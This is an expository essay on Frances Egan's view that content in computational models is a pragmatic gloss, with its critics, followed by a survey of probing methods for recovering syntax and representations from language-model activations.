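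The mathematical description would still be true if the filter were somewhere else. The filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, on signals that came from sounds, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. Egan expects that several senses may in fact use the same kind of filter.

Her second example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how we reach for things, in which the brain works out where the hand and the target are, then subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is 20 centimetres to the right of a fixed point and 10 in front of it, and a cup is 50 to the right and 35 in front, the hand has to move 30 to the right and 25 forward. Egan points out that a sailor can use the same subtraction to find the course to a buried treasure, given the distance and direction of both the ship and the treasure from the home port. Describing the brain's task as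 subtraction therefore lets us apply what we already know about subtraction to reaching.

### The theory and its gloss

An account of vision also has to explain how computing the function helps anyone to see. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (Egan 2018), the "theory proper" has five parts:

1. the mathematical function that the mechanism computes;
2. the algorithm by which it computes the function;
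3. the structures that the algorithm builds and maintains;
4. the processes that operate on those structures;
5. facts about the normal environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in brightness at several scales usually come from physical boundaries.

Egan calls the fifth part the ecological component. She argues that the five parts fully explain why the animal usually sees what is in front of it and why it sometimes fails to.

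Vision scientists add that the filter's output represents an edge. Egan calls this second kind of content cognitive content and places it in an "intentional gloss" that accompanies the theory. Marr named one structure in his theory EDGE. Egan says he could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" without changing the theory, since its role in processing identifies the structure. The name EDGE reminds readers what the structure contributes to seeing. In Egan's view, "this structure represents edges" is shorthand for the environmental facts in the fifth part.

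The gloss shows that a theory about zero-crossings is about the ability we want to explain, which we usually describe in terms of content, for example as seeing where things are. It also helps us keep track of a long process. Early in a project, it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet, as when researchers speak of an edge detector before they know how it detects edges.

It also lets us describe mistakes. In dim light, a shadow may cause the structure that edges normally cause, and we then say that the visual system has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. The filter has computed the Laplacian of a Gaussian correctly, but in these conditions that isn't enough to see what is there. A mechanism can also make a mathematical error. If it overheats, it might subtract incorrectly, and we could identify that error without knowing what the subtraction was for.

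### The same mechanism in another world

Egan tests the distinction with a thought experiment from her 2010 paper *Computational Models: A Modest Role for Content*, adapted from an example by Gabriel Segal. A mechanism called Visua computes the depth of nearby surfaces from small differences in the positions of points in the retinal images. Twin Visua is physically identical but belongs to a creature on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently. Its states correlate with shadows instead of the edges of objects, and detecting shadows helps the creature see its surroundings.

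| | Visua on Earth | Twin Visua on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | depth functions of the retinal images | the same |
| Algorithms and neurons | those that compute these functions | the same |
| What its states vary with | edges | shadows |
| Cognitive content | edges | shadows |

A publisher then wants one textbook to sell on both planets. Its author can't describe the mechanism as representing either edges or shadows, so the new edition uses a new word, "edgedow", for a more general property that covers both. It also needs a long appendix for each planet to explain how edgedows relate to what readers there want to know. Sales on Earth fall sharply, and the publisher goes back to separate interpretations.

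Egan concludes that a cognitive interpretation serves to answer local questions. "Edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but less useful to readers who want to know how they see tables.

The story clearly shows that the mathematical description can stay the same while the cognitive content changes. It is less convincing as an argument that our interests are the only reason to assign the content "edge" on Earth. The third row of the table, which belongs to the theory proper, also differs between the planets. Someone who thinks content depends on what a state tracks can say that Visua represents edges here because it tracks edges here, whatever textbook authors prefer. Egan needs a separate argument that tracking doesn't determine content.

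### Why tracking isn't enough

Philosophers have tried to define content by a natural relation between an internal state and the world, without using notions such as meaning. Egan discusses three versions of this approach and finds that each leaves several contents possible.

On the first account, a state means *cat* if cats cause it. But the retinal pattern a cat produces also causes the state, so the state might equally mean *cat-like pattern*.

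On the second approach, a state means whatever it has the biological function of indicating. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, the state that causes the snap could have the function of indicating flies, frog food or small dark moving things. Defenders of this approach have proposed all three, and which one is right affects when the frog makes a mistake. A frog that snaps at an airgun pellet has misrepresented the pellet if the state means *fly*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*.

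The third version relies on a structural match, like the match between a map and a city. Egan repeats the familiar point that such matches are easy to find, because one set of internal states will match many different things in the world. The triviality arguments against the mapping account rest on the same weakness.

Egan observes that scientists choose among these contents according to what they want to explain. An ecologist studying the frog's place in a pond will say *fly*, while someone studying its visual system may prefer *small dark moving thing*. Nicholas Shea, who defends a natural theory of content, reports in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that Egan finds an unrecognised pragmatic element in his theory too. Egan adds that a definition with enough conditions to leave only one content might be so complicated that we would wonder why that particular relation amounted to meaning.

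None of this proves that a natural theory is impossible, and Egan says it would be premature to abandon the project. But vision scientists have kept assigning contents successfully without such a theory, which is some evidence that they don't depend on one.

The linguist Noam Chomsky comes close to giving up talk of content altogether. He holds that when a theory calls a structure a representation of an edge, the phrase only classifies the structure by its role in processing, and the structure doesn't represent anything. Egan agrees with him about how the theory identifies its structures, but she thinks he overlooks the purpose of the gloss. We can do well or badly at seeing and at understanding speech, and a theory that never connected its structures with edges or sentences wouldn't explain how we do either. Chomsky's proposal would also make every intermediate state of an intelligent system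 a representation, so the word would have little use.

### From 1995 to *Deflating Mental Representation*

Egan's view has changed more in its details than in its main idea. She published *Computation and Content* in 1995, when philosophers were arguing over whether Marr's theory identifies visual states partly by what they represent in the world. She argued that the theory identifies these states by the function they help to compute, and that content connects the theory to the questions about vision that prompted it. Her 2010 paper described content as a gloss, and her 2014 paper distinguished and named mathematical and cognitive content.

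In 2025 Egan published *Deflating Mental Representation*, based on her Jean Nicod lectures. Orlandi's review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), places the book between realism about representation and fictionalism, which treats representations as useful fictions. The book covers everyday talk about beliefs and perceptual experience as well as science. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that we always assign content for some purpose.

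That last claim covers mathematical content too. In 2014 she called mathematical content essential, though she already said that we assign it for pragmatic reasons. In the summary of the book, she sees little point in asking whether brain structures "really represent" particular vectors. For her, the important point is that describing them as subtracting vectors captures the causes of successful reaching. This makes the account more uniform, but her realism must then depend entirely on the causal organization.

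### Does an explanation need cognitive content?

Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts mathematical content and defends cognitive content, which he takes Egan to reject. Egan replies in *Explaining Representation* that he has misunderstood her and that she is committed to both kinds of content. She denies only that cognitive content belongs to the theory proper, so the disagreement is about whether scientists could leave it out without losing part of the explanation.

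The theory can't leave out edges, because if we knew the filter's function but not that edges tend to produce zero-crossings, we couldn't explain why the filter helps anyone to see. Egan includes edges in the theory's fifth part, as the causes of certain states. A defender of cognitive content can answer that if edges normally cause a state and the animal uses that state to deal with edges, then it already represents edges in every sense that matters. If so, the word "represents" would add nothing to the fifth part only because that part already describes a representation.

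Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, puts a similar choice to Egan and others who want a position between realism and doing without content. He argues that such views either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into one of the two positions they were meant to avoid. Egan's best answer is that a state's causes and uses don't settle its content. The frog's state stands in the same causal relations whether we say it represents flies or frog food, so we must be adding something when we choose between those contents.

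A reader of her summary raised a further problem. If scientists begin with an ability such as seeing where things are, they have already used a notion of content to decide what to study. Egan agrees, but says it doesn't follow that their explanation uses such a notion. This seems right, because a biologist can begin by asking what makes an animal alive and end with a purely chemical explanation.

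### Place cells and face cells

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. William Bechtel argues that researchers studying these cells are trying to find out what they represent, so content is a goal of the research and not just a gloss on it. Egan replies that the researchers' achievement was to discover which conditions make a cell fire and how its firing guides the rat. In her view, once they know that, saying that the cell represents a place adds nothing of theoretical importance. She accepts that guesses about content helped them find the cells.

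Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, offers a harder case. He accepts Egan's two tests for whether content belongs to the theory proper. The tests require that scientists use the content to tell one kind of state from another, and that something other than their convenience determine it. He argues that the content in a 2017 study of monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao passes both.

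Chang and Tsao marked landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, on photographs of 200 faces. They then described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. A face cell multiplies each of the 50 numbers by a corresponding weight and adds the results, an operation called a dot product.

Suppose two numbers describe a face, 2 for width and −1 for skin tone. A cell with weights of 3 and 0 gives 6, and a cell with weights of 0 and 3 gives −3. Both cells compute a dot product, but the first responds to shape and the second to appearance. Chang and Tsao say that the two main groups of cells use the same coding scheme but encode different things. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers tell the cells apart by content, because the mathematical function doesn't distinguish them.

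Heemskerk considers the reply that the cells compute different functions after all, because multiplying the first number by 3 isn't the same as multiplying the second by 3. He says that the weights come from how each cell responds to features of real faces, and that without those features the weights are arbitrary numbers from which we can learn nothing about recognizing anyone.

To pass the second test, he limits a cell's content to what both the system in front of it can detect and the parts of the brain that receive its signals can decode. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond to every rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter with an electrode can tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain can't, so the difference isn't part of the cell's content. Lee de-Wit and colleagues had already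 complained that neuroscientists often study what an experimenter can read from brain activity instead of what the brain can read.

Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells. Heemskerk acknowledges that it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the cells in the same way. He also concedes that "these cells represent faces" is a gloss. The content he defends is a precisely defined set of shape measurements.

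His case shows that the name of a function, such as "dot product", isn't enough to identify a mechanism's role in an ability. It is a weaker objection to the rest of Egan's account, because she can include causal facts, such as which features make a cell fire and which of its signals later cells can use, in the theory proper without calling them content. Heemskerk would answer that these facts narrow the content down much further than Egan's fifth part does, since that part also includes irrelevant regularities, such as that faces usually come with hands.

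Heemskerk also imagines that a sound comes to accompany every face shape, and that the cells now carry information about the sound. The monkey would then either stop recognizing faces or have to recognize them by a different strategy. But the cells can carry information about the sound only if the receptors that feed them respond to sound. In Egan's story of the two planets, nothing inside the creature differs, so Heemskerk's example doesn't settle what we should say about a change in the surroundings alone.

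Rescorla defends content on different grounds. Many psychologists describe perception as a kind of statistical inference, in which the brain combines sensory input with what it already expects. Rescorla points out that they identify the perceptual states in their models as estimates of, for example, an object's shape, so content is part of the explanation. Egan replies that these models don't yet specify the internal structures that serve as vehicles for the content. Until someone finds those structures, we can't tell whether the contents are essential to them or only a gloss, and researchers have no other way to describe the states.

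### Could computation itself be partly a gloss?

If content is a gloss and helped to determine what a system computes, computation would also be partly a gloss. Shagrir presses this point in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with a gate whose output voltage is low only when both inputs are low. Someone can read this gate as either AND or OR.

Shagrir connects the gate to a robot arm in two ways. In the first, a touch on either side of the arm's gripping surface produces a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. The arm therefore moves if something touches one or both sides, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second, a touch produces a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The arm now moves only if something touches both sides, and we say that the gate computes AND. The gate is the same in both cases, so something outside it must make the difference.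 Shagrir says the difference is in what the voltages represent, since a touch is represented by a high voltage in the first case and a low voltage in the second.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan agrees that facts outside the gate matter, but says they are causal facts about which voltages reach it and what happens next. These facts may make it natural to say that a voltage represents a touch, but the causes, not the content, explain why the arm moves. In her view, specifying what the gate does with each voltage leaves nothing for content to determine.

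Egan is right that an engineer could describe both arms completely in terms of wires and voltages. But if the sensors and the motor help to determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, the gate's mathematical description depends on its surroundings, which conflicts with her claim that Marr's filter would compute the same function in an eye, an ear or a vat. To keep that claim, she could say that the gate on its own has only a pattern of voltages, which we can call AND or OR, and that the function belongs to the whole arm. This fits well with her remark that we assign even mathematical content for pragmatic reasons. Shagrir could then say that she has accepted much of his conclusion, because the theory now includes only the pattern of voltages, and the choice between AND and OR is part of the gloss.

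Facchin (2022) raises a different objection in *Troubles with mathematical contents*. He argues that mathematical contents fail the tests philosophers set for any theory of content, because nothing natural makes them determinate. Egan can hardly deny this, since she doubts that any natural relation connects a brain structure with one particular number. But she assigns mathematical content to describe a causal pattern, and a description can do that well even if another would work equally well, just as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

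### Can the mathematics be literally true of a brain?

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff argues that computational models can't be literally true of brains. He makes the case against Marr's filter in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*. The formula for the filter treats brightness as smooth and free of noise, adds up values over an infinite area, and is infinitely precise. Neurons can do none of this. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules, without concluding that real molecules exert none. Kirchhoff thinks neuroscientists should likewise use the formula without claiming that the brain computes it.

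Egan answers that all theories leave things out, and that a model can be approximately true and open to correction. She also objects that if idealization keeps brains from computing, then laptops don't compute either, since they are noisy and finite too. Kirchhoff says that his argument is about biology and doesn't depend on what we say about laptops, though he grants that a physical computer doesn't compute the exact formula.

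Much of this dispute disappears if we state the claim about the brain more modestly. No physical system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian over an infinite area. But a system could literally compute the small version in the table above, with eight points and whole numbers, and a patch of retina could compute something similar within a stated margin of error. We can use the ideal formula to decide which finite function to look for, then test by experiment whether neurons compute it.

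Kirchhoff's second objection doesn't depend on idealization. On Egan's account, a calculator adds only under an interpretation, because its circuits aren't numbers. Kirchhoff says that being able to interpret a system as adding doesn't show that it really adds. Egan asks what more adding could require than a causal organization that we can interpret this way. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," she writes. Kirchhoff replies that some interpretations are correct and others aren't. Putnam's rock is a good reason to agree with him, since we can interpret the rock as computing too.

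### What makes a realization function the right one?

Egan defines an adder as a system whose physical states can be mapped to numbers so that causally related states correspond to numbers and their sum. If any mapping will do, the triviality arguments apply to her definition as much as to the mapping account. They apply first to the realization function, because it groups physical states into vehicles, and Putnam's proof depends on grouping them freely. If we can group physical states however we like, a defender of content can reasonably ask how vehicles are any more real than contents.

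Egan gives parts of an answer but no full theory of implementation. She requires the vehicles to cause one another over a sufficient range of inputs, which excludes the rock. In a 2012 paper, she discusses Chalmers's automata with separate components and presents their strict conditions for implementation as one reason to use them against Putnam and Searle. She adds her own requirement that the realization function isolate the causal structure responsible for the ability we want to explain. According to Shagrir, Egan uses this requirement in her book to dismiss deviant mappings because they don't explain anything.

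She compares vehicles with genes. Molecular biologists group chemically different structures together because they have the same power to produce certain proteins. Biologists didn't choose these groups to fit a result, and the groupings can be wrong. Similarly, we can test a grouping of brain states. Swapping two physical states that belong to the same vehicle shouldn't affect the animal's performance, but swapping states that belong to different vehicles should affect it in the way the theory predicts.

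The demand for explanation also excludes the box with the painted zero, because its paper record doesn't help explain the display. It would exclude Chalmers's machine that really tests for primes before displaying 0, unless we counted the testing itself among the abilities to be explained.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as pragmatic. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for brain activity that goes along with something they take to be its content, such as a flash of light. So if content depends on our interests, vehicles may too. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for such a stimulus or behaviour, but replies that this concerns how they discover vehicles. A geologist may look for oil because somebody wants to sell it, but the oil is there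 regardless of what anyone wants.

A harder problem comes from Egan's own remark that explanatory relevance is "in part, a pragmatic notion". If our interests decide what counts as an explanation, and only an explanatory grouping gives us real vehicles, then our interests seem to decide which vehicles are real. Egan can partly answer this by saying that we choose which ability to explain, and causes then determine which groupings explain it. An interest in hearts, for example, doesn't make a frog's heartbeat the explanation of how it catches flies. But this reply doesn't settle cases like Shagrir's gate with three voltage levels, where two groupings predict the device's behaviour equally well. Her account doesn't rule out that both groupings pick out real vehicles.

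Her answer therefore works best when a system has an ability that needs explaining. A rock can't add or see, so no scientist needs a realization function for it, and Egan says she isn't offering a general theory of representation. Like other appeals to our interests, this answer doesn't help Chalmers defend computational sufficiency. For systems that can do something impressive, Egan adds a causal requirement. She is willing to count patterns of activity inside an artificial neural network as representations, but only if they help to cause the performance that the content is supposed to help us understand.

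## Reading linguistic structure from a neural network's activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. It turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. These numbers are the network's activations. In modern models, a word's vector depends on both the word and the rest of the sentence. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which every word except the root attaches to the word it depends on. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence. A reader who used only word order could mistakenly conclude that the store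 was out of food.

Nobody gives a language model these trees during its ordinary training, but researchers have found ways to recover them from its activations. This raises the question of whether the network represents the trees or merely has activations that someone can map onto them.

### The structural probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations, without changing the network. One of the best known is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) and applied to ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018.

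The probe relies on the fact that the number of steps between each pair of words fully determines which words are linked, since linked words are exactly those one step apart. If the distances between word vectors matched the numbers of steps, we could recover the links from the vectors. But activations also carry a great deal that has nothing to do with grammar. So the probe first multiplies each vector by a matrix *B*, which can stretch some directions and discard others, and then measures the squared distance:

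*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors for two words. We subtract one from the other, multiply the result by *B*, square each entry of the product and add up the squares.

Take the sentence "The old dog slept". "The" and "old" both attach to "dog", which attaches to "slept". Suppose a tiny network gives each word four numbers:

- the: (2, 0, 0, 7)
- old: (0, 2, 0, 1)
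- dog: (0, 0, 0, 4)
- slept: (0, 0, 2, 9)

Let *B* halve the first three numbers and drop the fourth. "The" then becomes (1, 0, 0) and "old" becomes (0, 1, 0), so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before *B* | Squared distance after *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| old, dog | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| dog, slept | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| the, old | 2 | 44 | 2 |
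| the, slept | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| old, slept | 2 | 72 | 2 |

Before the transformation, the closest pair is "the" and "slept", which the tree doesn't link. Afterwards, every squared distance matches the tree. Ordinary distances could not match it, because two words that are each 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, which leaves no place for a third neighbor. Squared distances avoid this problem, and Hewitt and Manning found that they also worked better in practice.

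To find *B*, they used thousands of sentences that people had annotated with trees. Training adjusts *B* to make this total as small as possible:

Σ over sentences (1/*n*²) Σ over pairs of words |*T*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *j*)|

*T*(*i*, *j*) is the number of steps between words *i* and *j* in the tree, and *n* is the number of words in the sentence. To test the probe on a new sentence, we join all its words by the set of links with the smallest total distance, and count how many of these links are in the annotated tree. In the example, the distances before applying *B* would give two correct links out of three.

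Hewitt and Manning compared the two models with several baselines that shouldn't be able to parse.

| What the links come from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context | 26.8% |
| linking each word to the next, without any vectors | 48.9% |
| averages of the word vectors, with nearby words counting more | 51.7% |
| the word vectors after one layer with random weights | 59.8% |
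| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, seventh layer | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, fifteenth layer | 82.5% |

A second probe used the length of the transformed vectors to estimate each word's depth in the tree, which gives the links a direction. It identified the root of 90.1% of sentences using BERT-large's sixteenth layer, compared with 64.4% using the random layer. Reducing BERT-large's vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64 or 128 preserved enough information to recover the trees about as well. Hewitt and Manning took these results as evidence that the geometry of the vectors implicitly contains entire syntax trees.

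### How much of the fit comes from the probe

A fit to a single sentence would be uninformative. In the example, the three differences between "dog" and the other words point in independent directions, so we can choose a matrix that sends them wherever we like. A different *B* would fit a wrong tree, in which "the" and "old" attach to "slept", just as exactly. With 1,024 numbers per word, we could fit a wrong tree to nearly any sentence of ordinary length. The result is informative only because one matrix has to work for all sentences, including new ones.

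But a probe that works on new sentences may itself have learned the grammar from the annotated trees. Engineers train parsers, programs that work out a sentence's tree, in much the same way. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) remarks that the main difference between a parser and a syntactic probe is how the researcher intends to use it. Hewitt and Manning argued that their probe was too simple to learn to parse from just any informative vectors, and their baselines' low scores support this. They also expected a deep neural network used as a probe to recover trees more accurately, so a higher score isn't in itself better evidence about the network under study.

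*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do on its own. Suppose the real task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might always be number 17 and "ran" always number 3. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing the label for each word. For links in the tree, the control task randomly assigns each word to always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

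| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| parts of speech, small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| parts of speech, the same with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| links, bilinear (one matrix relating two vectors) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| links, small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

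The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real parts of speech, and the random attachments slightly better than the real links. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes for the layers of deep networks, compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Selectivity can also reveal differences between layers that accuracy misses. A small neural network used as a probe identified parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from a layer with random weights and 97.0% from ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the random layer and 8.8 on the trained one. According to Hewitt and Liang, the probe can easily identify a word from its vector in the random layer and then look up the word's usual part of speech. The random layer received ELMo's trained word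 vectors, but its own weights contained nothing learned about how words combine.

### Why the information is always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding structure in the network and learning the task. They define probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which seeing the vectors reduces our uncertainty about the grammatical property:

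*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property *T* before we see the vectors *R*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards. A probe's errors put an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. On this definition, we should always use the most accurate probe we can train, because it gives the tightest estimate.

A network computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the syntax tree than the sentence does. If the vectors contain real numbers, different sentences almost certainly produce different vectors, so the vectors determine the sentence and no information about the tree is lost. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

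They measured how much of the information comes from individual words. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A vector that depended only on the word reduced it to 0.39 bits, and BERT's vector reduced it to 0.23. For the type of link between two words, such as subject or object, the uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with the words alone and to 0.45 with BERT. BERT's advantage over the words alone, 12% of the original uncertainty, was the largest in any of the eleven languages they tested.

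Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks because they penalize memorization, which is a normal part of knowing a language. That's a fair point about language learning, but Hewitt and Liang want to know whether the network or the probe did the learning, and mutual information doesn't distinguish the two. Pimentel and colleagues recognize that most researchers care about how easily a probe can extract the information. They recommend a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't give one.

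### The mapping account again

A network doesn't represent a tree just because a probe can map its activations onto the tree. Claiming that it does repeats the mistake in the mapping account of implementation.

| Implementation | Probing |
|---|---|
| the physical states of a rock or a box | the activations |
| the states of an automaton | positions in a grammatical tree |
| the mapping from physical to formal states | the probe |
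| fitting the mapping to the automaton's run | training the probe on annotated trees |
| a strip of paper that records every input | vectors that differ for every sentence |

A probe fitted to one sentence is like Putnam's rock, and testing it on new sentences rules it out just as the counterfactual condition rules out the rock. The box with the painted zero is harder to rule out because its mapping worked for any input, even though whoever wrote the mapping had done all the division. The same problem arises for probes if we give every sentence its own set of random vectors. The vectors determine the sentence, so by the argument of Pimentel and colleagues they contain all the information about its syntax. An unlimited probe could look up the sentence and parse it, but the probe would do all the parsing.

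Restricting the probe to a single matrix limits how much of the parsing it can do itself, much as requiring simple mappings limited what the mapping could do in the case of implementation. We can also apply Scott Aaronson's test for a waterfall that supposedly plays chess, and ask whether consulting the vectors makes the task easier. With the same kind of probe, 77.0% of links were correct using ELMo's first layer and 59.8% using the random layer. So training made the trees easier to extract, and ELMo's layer did some of the computation needed to find them. This is evidence about the network, and we have nothing comparable for a rock.

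The probe doesn't show whether the network uses the trees. It is the researcher's tool, and there may be no part of the network that reads the activations in the same way. Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in ways that the operations working on it don't use. For example, the worn contacts of the lamp switch recorded the number of presses, but nothing in the switch responded to the wear.

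### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns each into a test. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
3. the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

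A model has read "The keys next to the counter" and has to predict the next word. "Are" is correct because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "counter", is singular. We want to test whether the vector at "counter" in some middle layer (the vehicle) represents that the subject is plural (the content).

**Information.** We collect many sentences with singular and plural subjects, record the vector just before each verb, and train a probe to predict the subject's number. The condition holds if the probe succeeds on new sentences. A good test set would include many sentences in which the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Otherwise, a probe that only read the number of the nearest noun, such as "counter", would do well. Harding stresses that information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. A single vector carries no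 information until we have a way of decoding it.

This condition excludes very little if the probe can be arbitrarily powerful, so most exclusions come from the other two conditions.

To show that a model uses the information a vector carries about whether the subject is singular or plural, Harding requires that removing it make the model's performance worse in the way we would expect from losing that particular information. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10%. We alter the vector so that probes can no longer detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and leave everything else it carries unchanged. If the model used the information, the two probabilities should move towards each other. If "were" became the most likely word instead, the prediction would have changed in tense, which is not evidence that the model used the subject's number.

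Both halves of the test are difficult to carry out. We don't know how the later layers decode the vector, so Harding uses a set of probes as stand-ins, and the alteration has to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. We also can't check everything else the vector carries. An alteration meant to remove the subject's number might also scramble the tree, and the model might then choose the wrong verb because it could no longer identify the subject. Harding treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approximate to different degrees.

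**Misrepresentation.** Suppose that in a similar sentence the model wrongly prefers "is", and the probes classify the subject as singular. We change the vector so that they classify it as plural, again leaving the rest unchanged. If "are" becomes more likely, the vector had misrepresented the subject's number. If it doesn't, the error probably arises elsewhere, for example in a later layer. A vector with no information about number wouldn't misrepresent it.

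The second condition requires, as Egan does, that the activations contribute causally to the performance that the content is meant to explain. It would exclude the random vectors if no later layer responded to the syntax someone could work out from them. But more than one content can meet the conditions. In "The keys next to the counter are", the subject is also the first noun, so a vector that the model uses might represent the number of either. "Next to the counters, the key is" separates the two, because the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. Harding accepts that if no inputs or alterations can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

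*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same condition on information and a closely related one on use, but drops the condition on misrepresentation. It argues that correct representation isn't enough to explain success, nor misrepresentation to explain failure, so a test for representation needn't include either. Unlike Harding, the paper also doesn't make representation relative to a task. This makes little practical difference in the keys example, but the test for misrepresentation is still worth running because it can distinguish an error about the subject from an error in matching the verb to it.

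### Structural correspondence

Harding's conditions suit a single property with a few possible values, such as singular or plural. The claim tested with the structural probe is instead about relations, namely that distances between vectors mirror distances in a tree. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and a city.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that such correspondences are cheap. There might even be a way of matching the slightly different hues of a person's neurons with objects around them, but nothing in the brain responds to those hues. So a correspondence supports representation only if the system exploits it, which involves two requirements:

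- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing responds to the relations between the internal states.
- **Success relevance:** how well the system does its task depends on how closely those relations match the structure outside.

The second requirement excludes accidental matches. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the brain might respond to those activations, but the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

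Causal sensitivity is stricter than Harding's condition on use. For the structural probe, it requires later layers to respond to the distance between the vector for "keys" and other vectors, as *B* measures it, and not just to the vector itself. Success relevance also requires the model to choose the right verb more often when the distances match the tree more closely. Hewitt and Manning suggested that agreement between subject and verb might work this way, because a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to the other nouns. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows a few sentences in which BERT's vectors for the subject and verb stay close together even when several other nouns come between them. But BERT had already received the verb in these sentences, so they don't show that the distances help it choose one.

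Williams mainly asks whether models that work only with text can represent things outside text, and gives some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a language model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" partly by adding a particular vector. When they added the same vector in prompts about other countries, the model often shifted towards naming those countries' capitals, though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

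To assess success relevance, we must decide what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people knew. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which description of the task applies, because training determines which outcomes shaped the model's behaviour. The problem is less serious for grammar, since "are" after "The keys next to the counter" is both the correct verb and the one people normally write.

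A correspondence can also be a side effect of another one. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model's vectors for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours. The vectors may reflect only how people use those words, which itself mirrors the colours. Similarly, vectors could match distances in a syntax tree only because they track how far apart words are in the sentence, since words linked in the tree often stand next to each other. In Hewitt and Manning's test, joining each word to its neighbour gave almost half the correct links.

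### Syntax in current language models

Current models can hold long, fluent conversations, so there is little doubt that they have a command of ordinary grammar, but what produces it is still an open question. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) says that earlier work provides good evidence of syntactic structure in activations, but that it is unclear whether probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristics and statistical patterns. It therefore tests the structural probe and a more recent one under a range of linguistic conditions instead of relying on one average score.

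Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, are more confident. Replying to commentators on an earlier article, they hold that language models represent hierarchical structure, and cite behavioural tests, probes and experiments that intervene on activations. Some of the representations carry over from one language to another. But they concede that the trees inside models can be wrong, that models don't always generalize as people do, and that linguistic theory still describes human language better.

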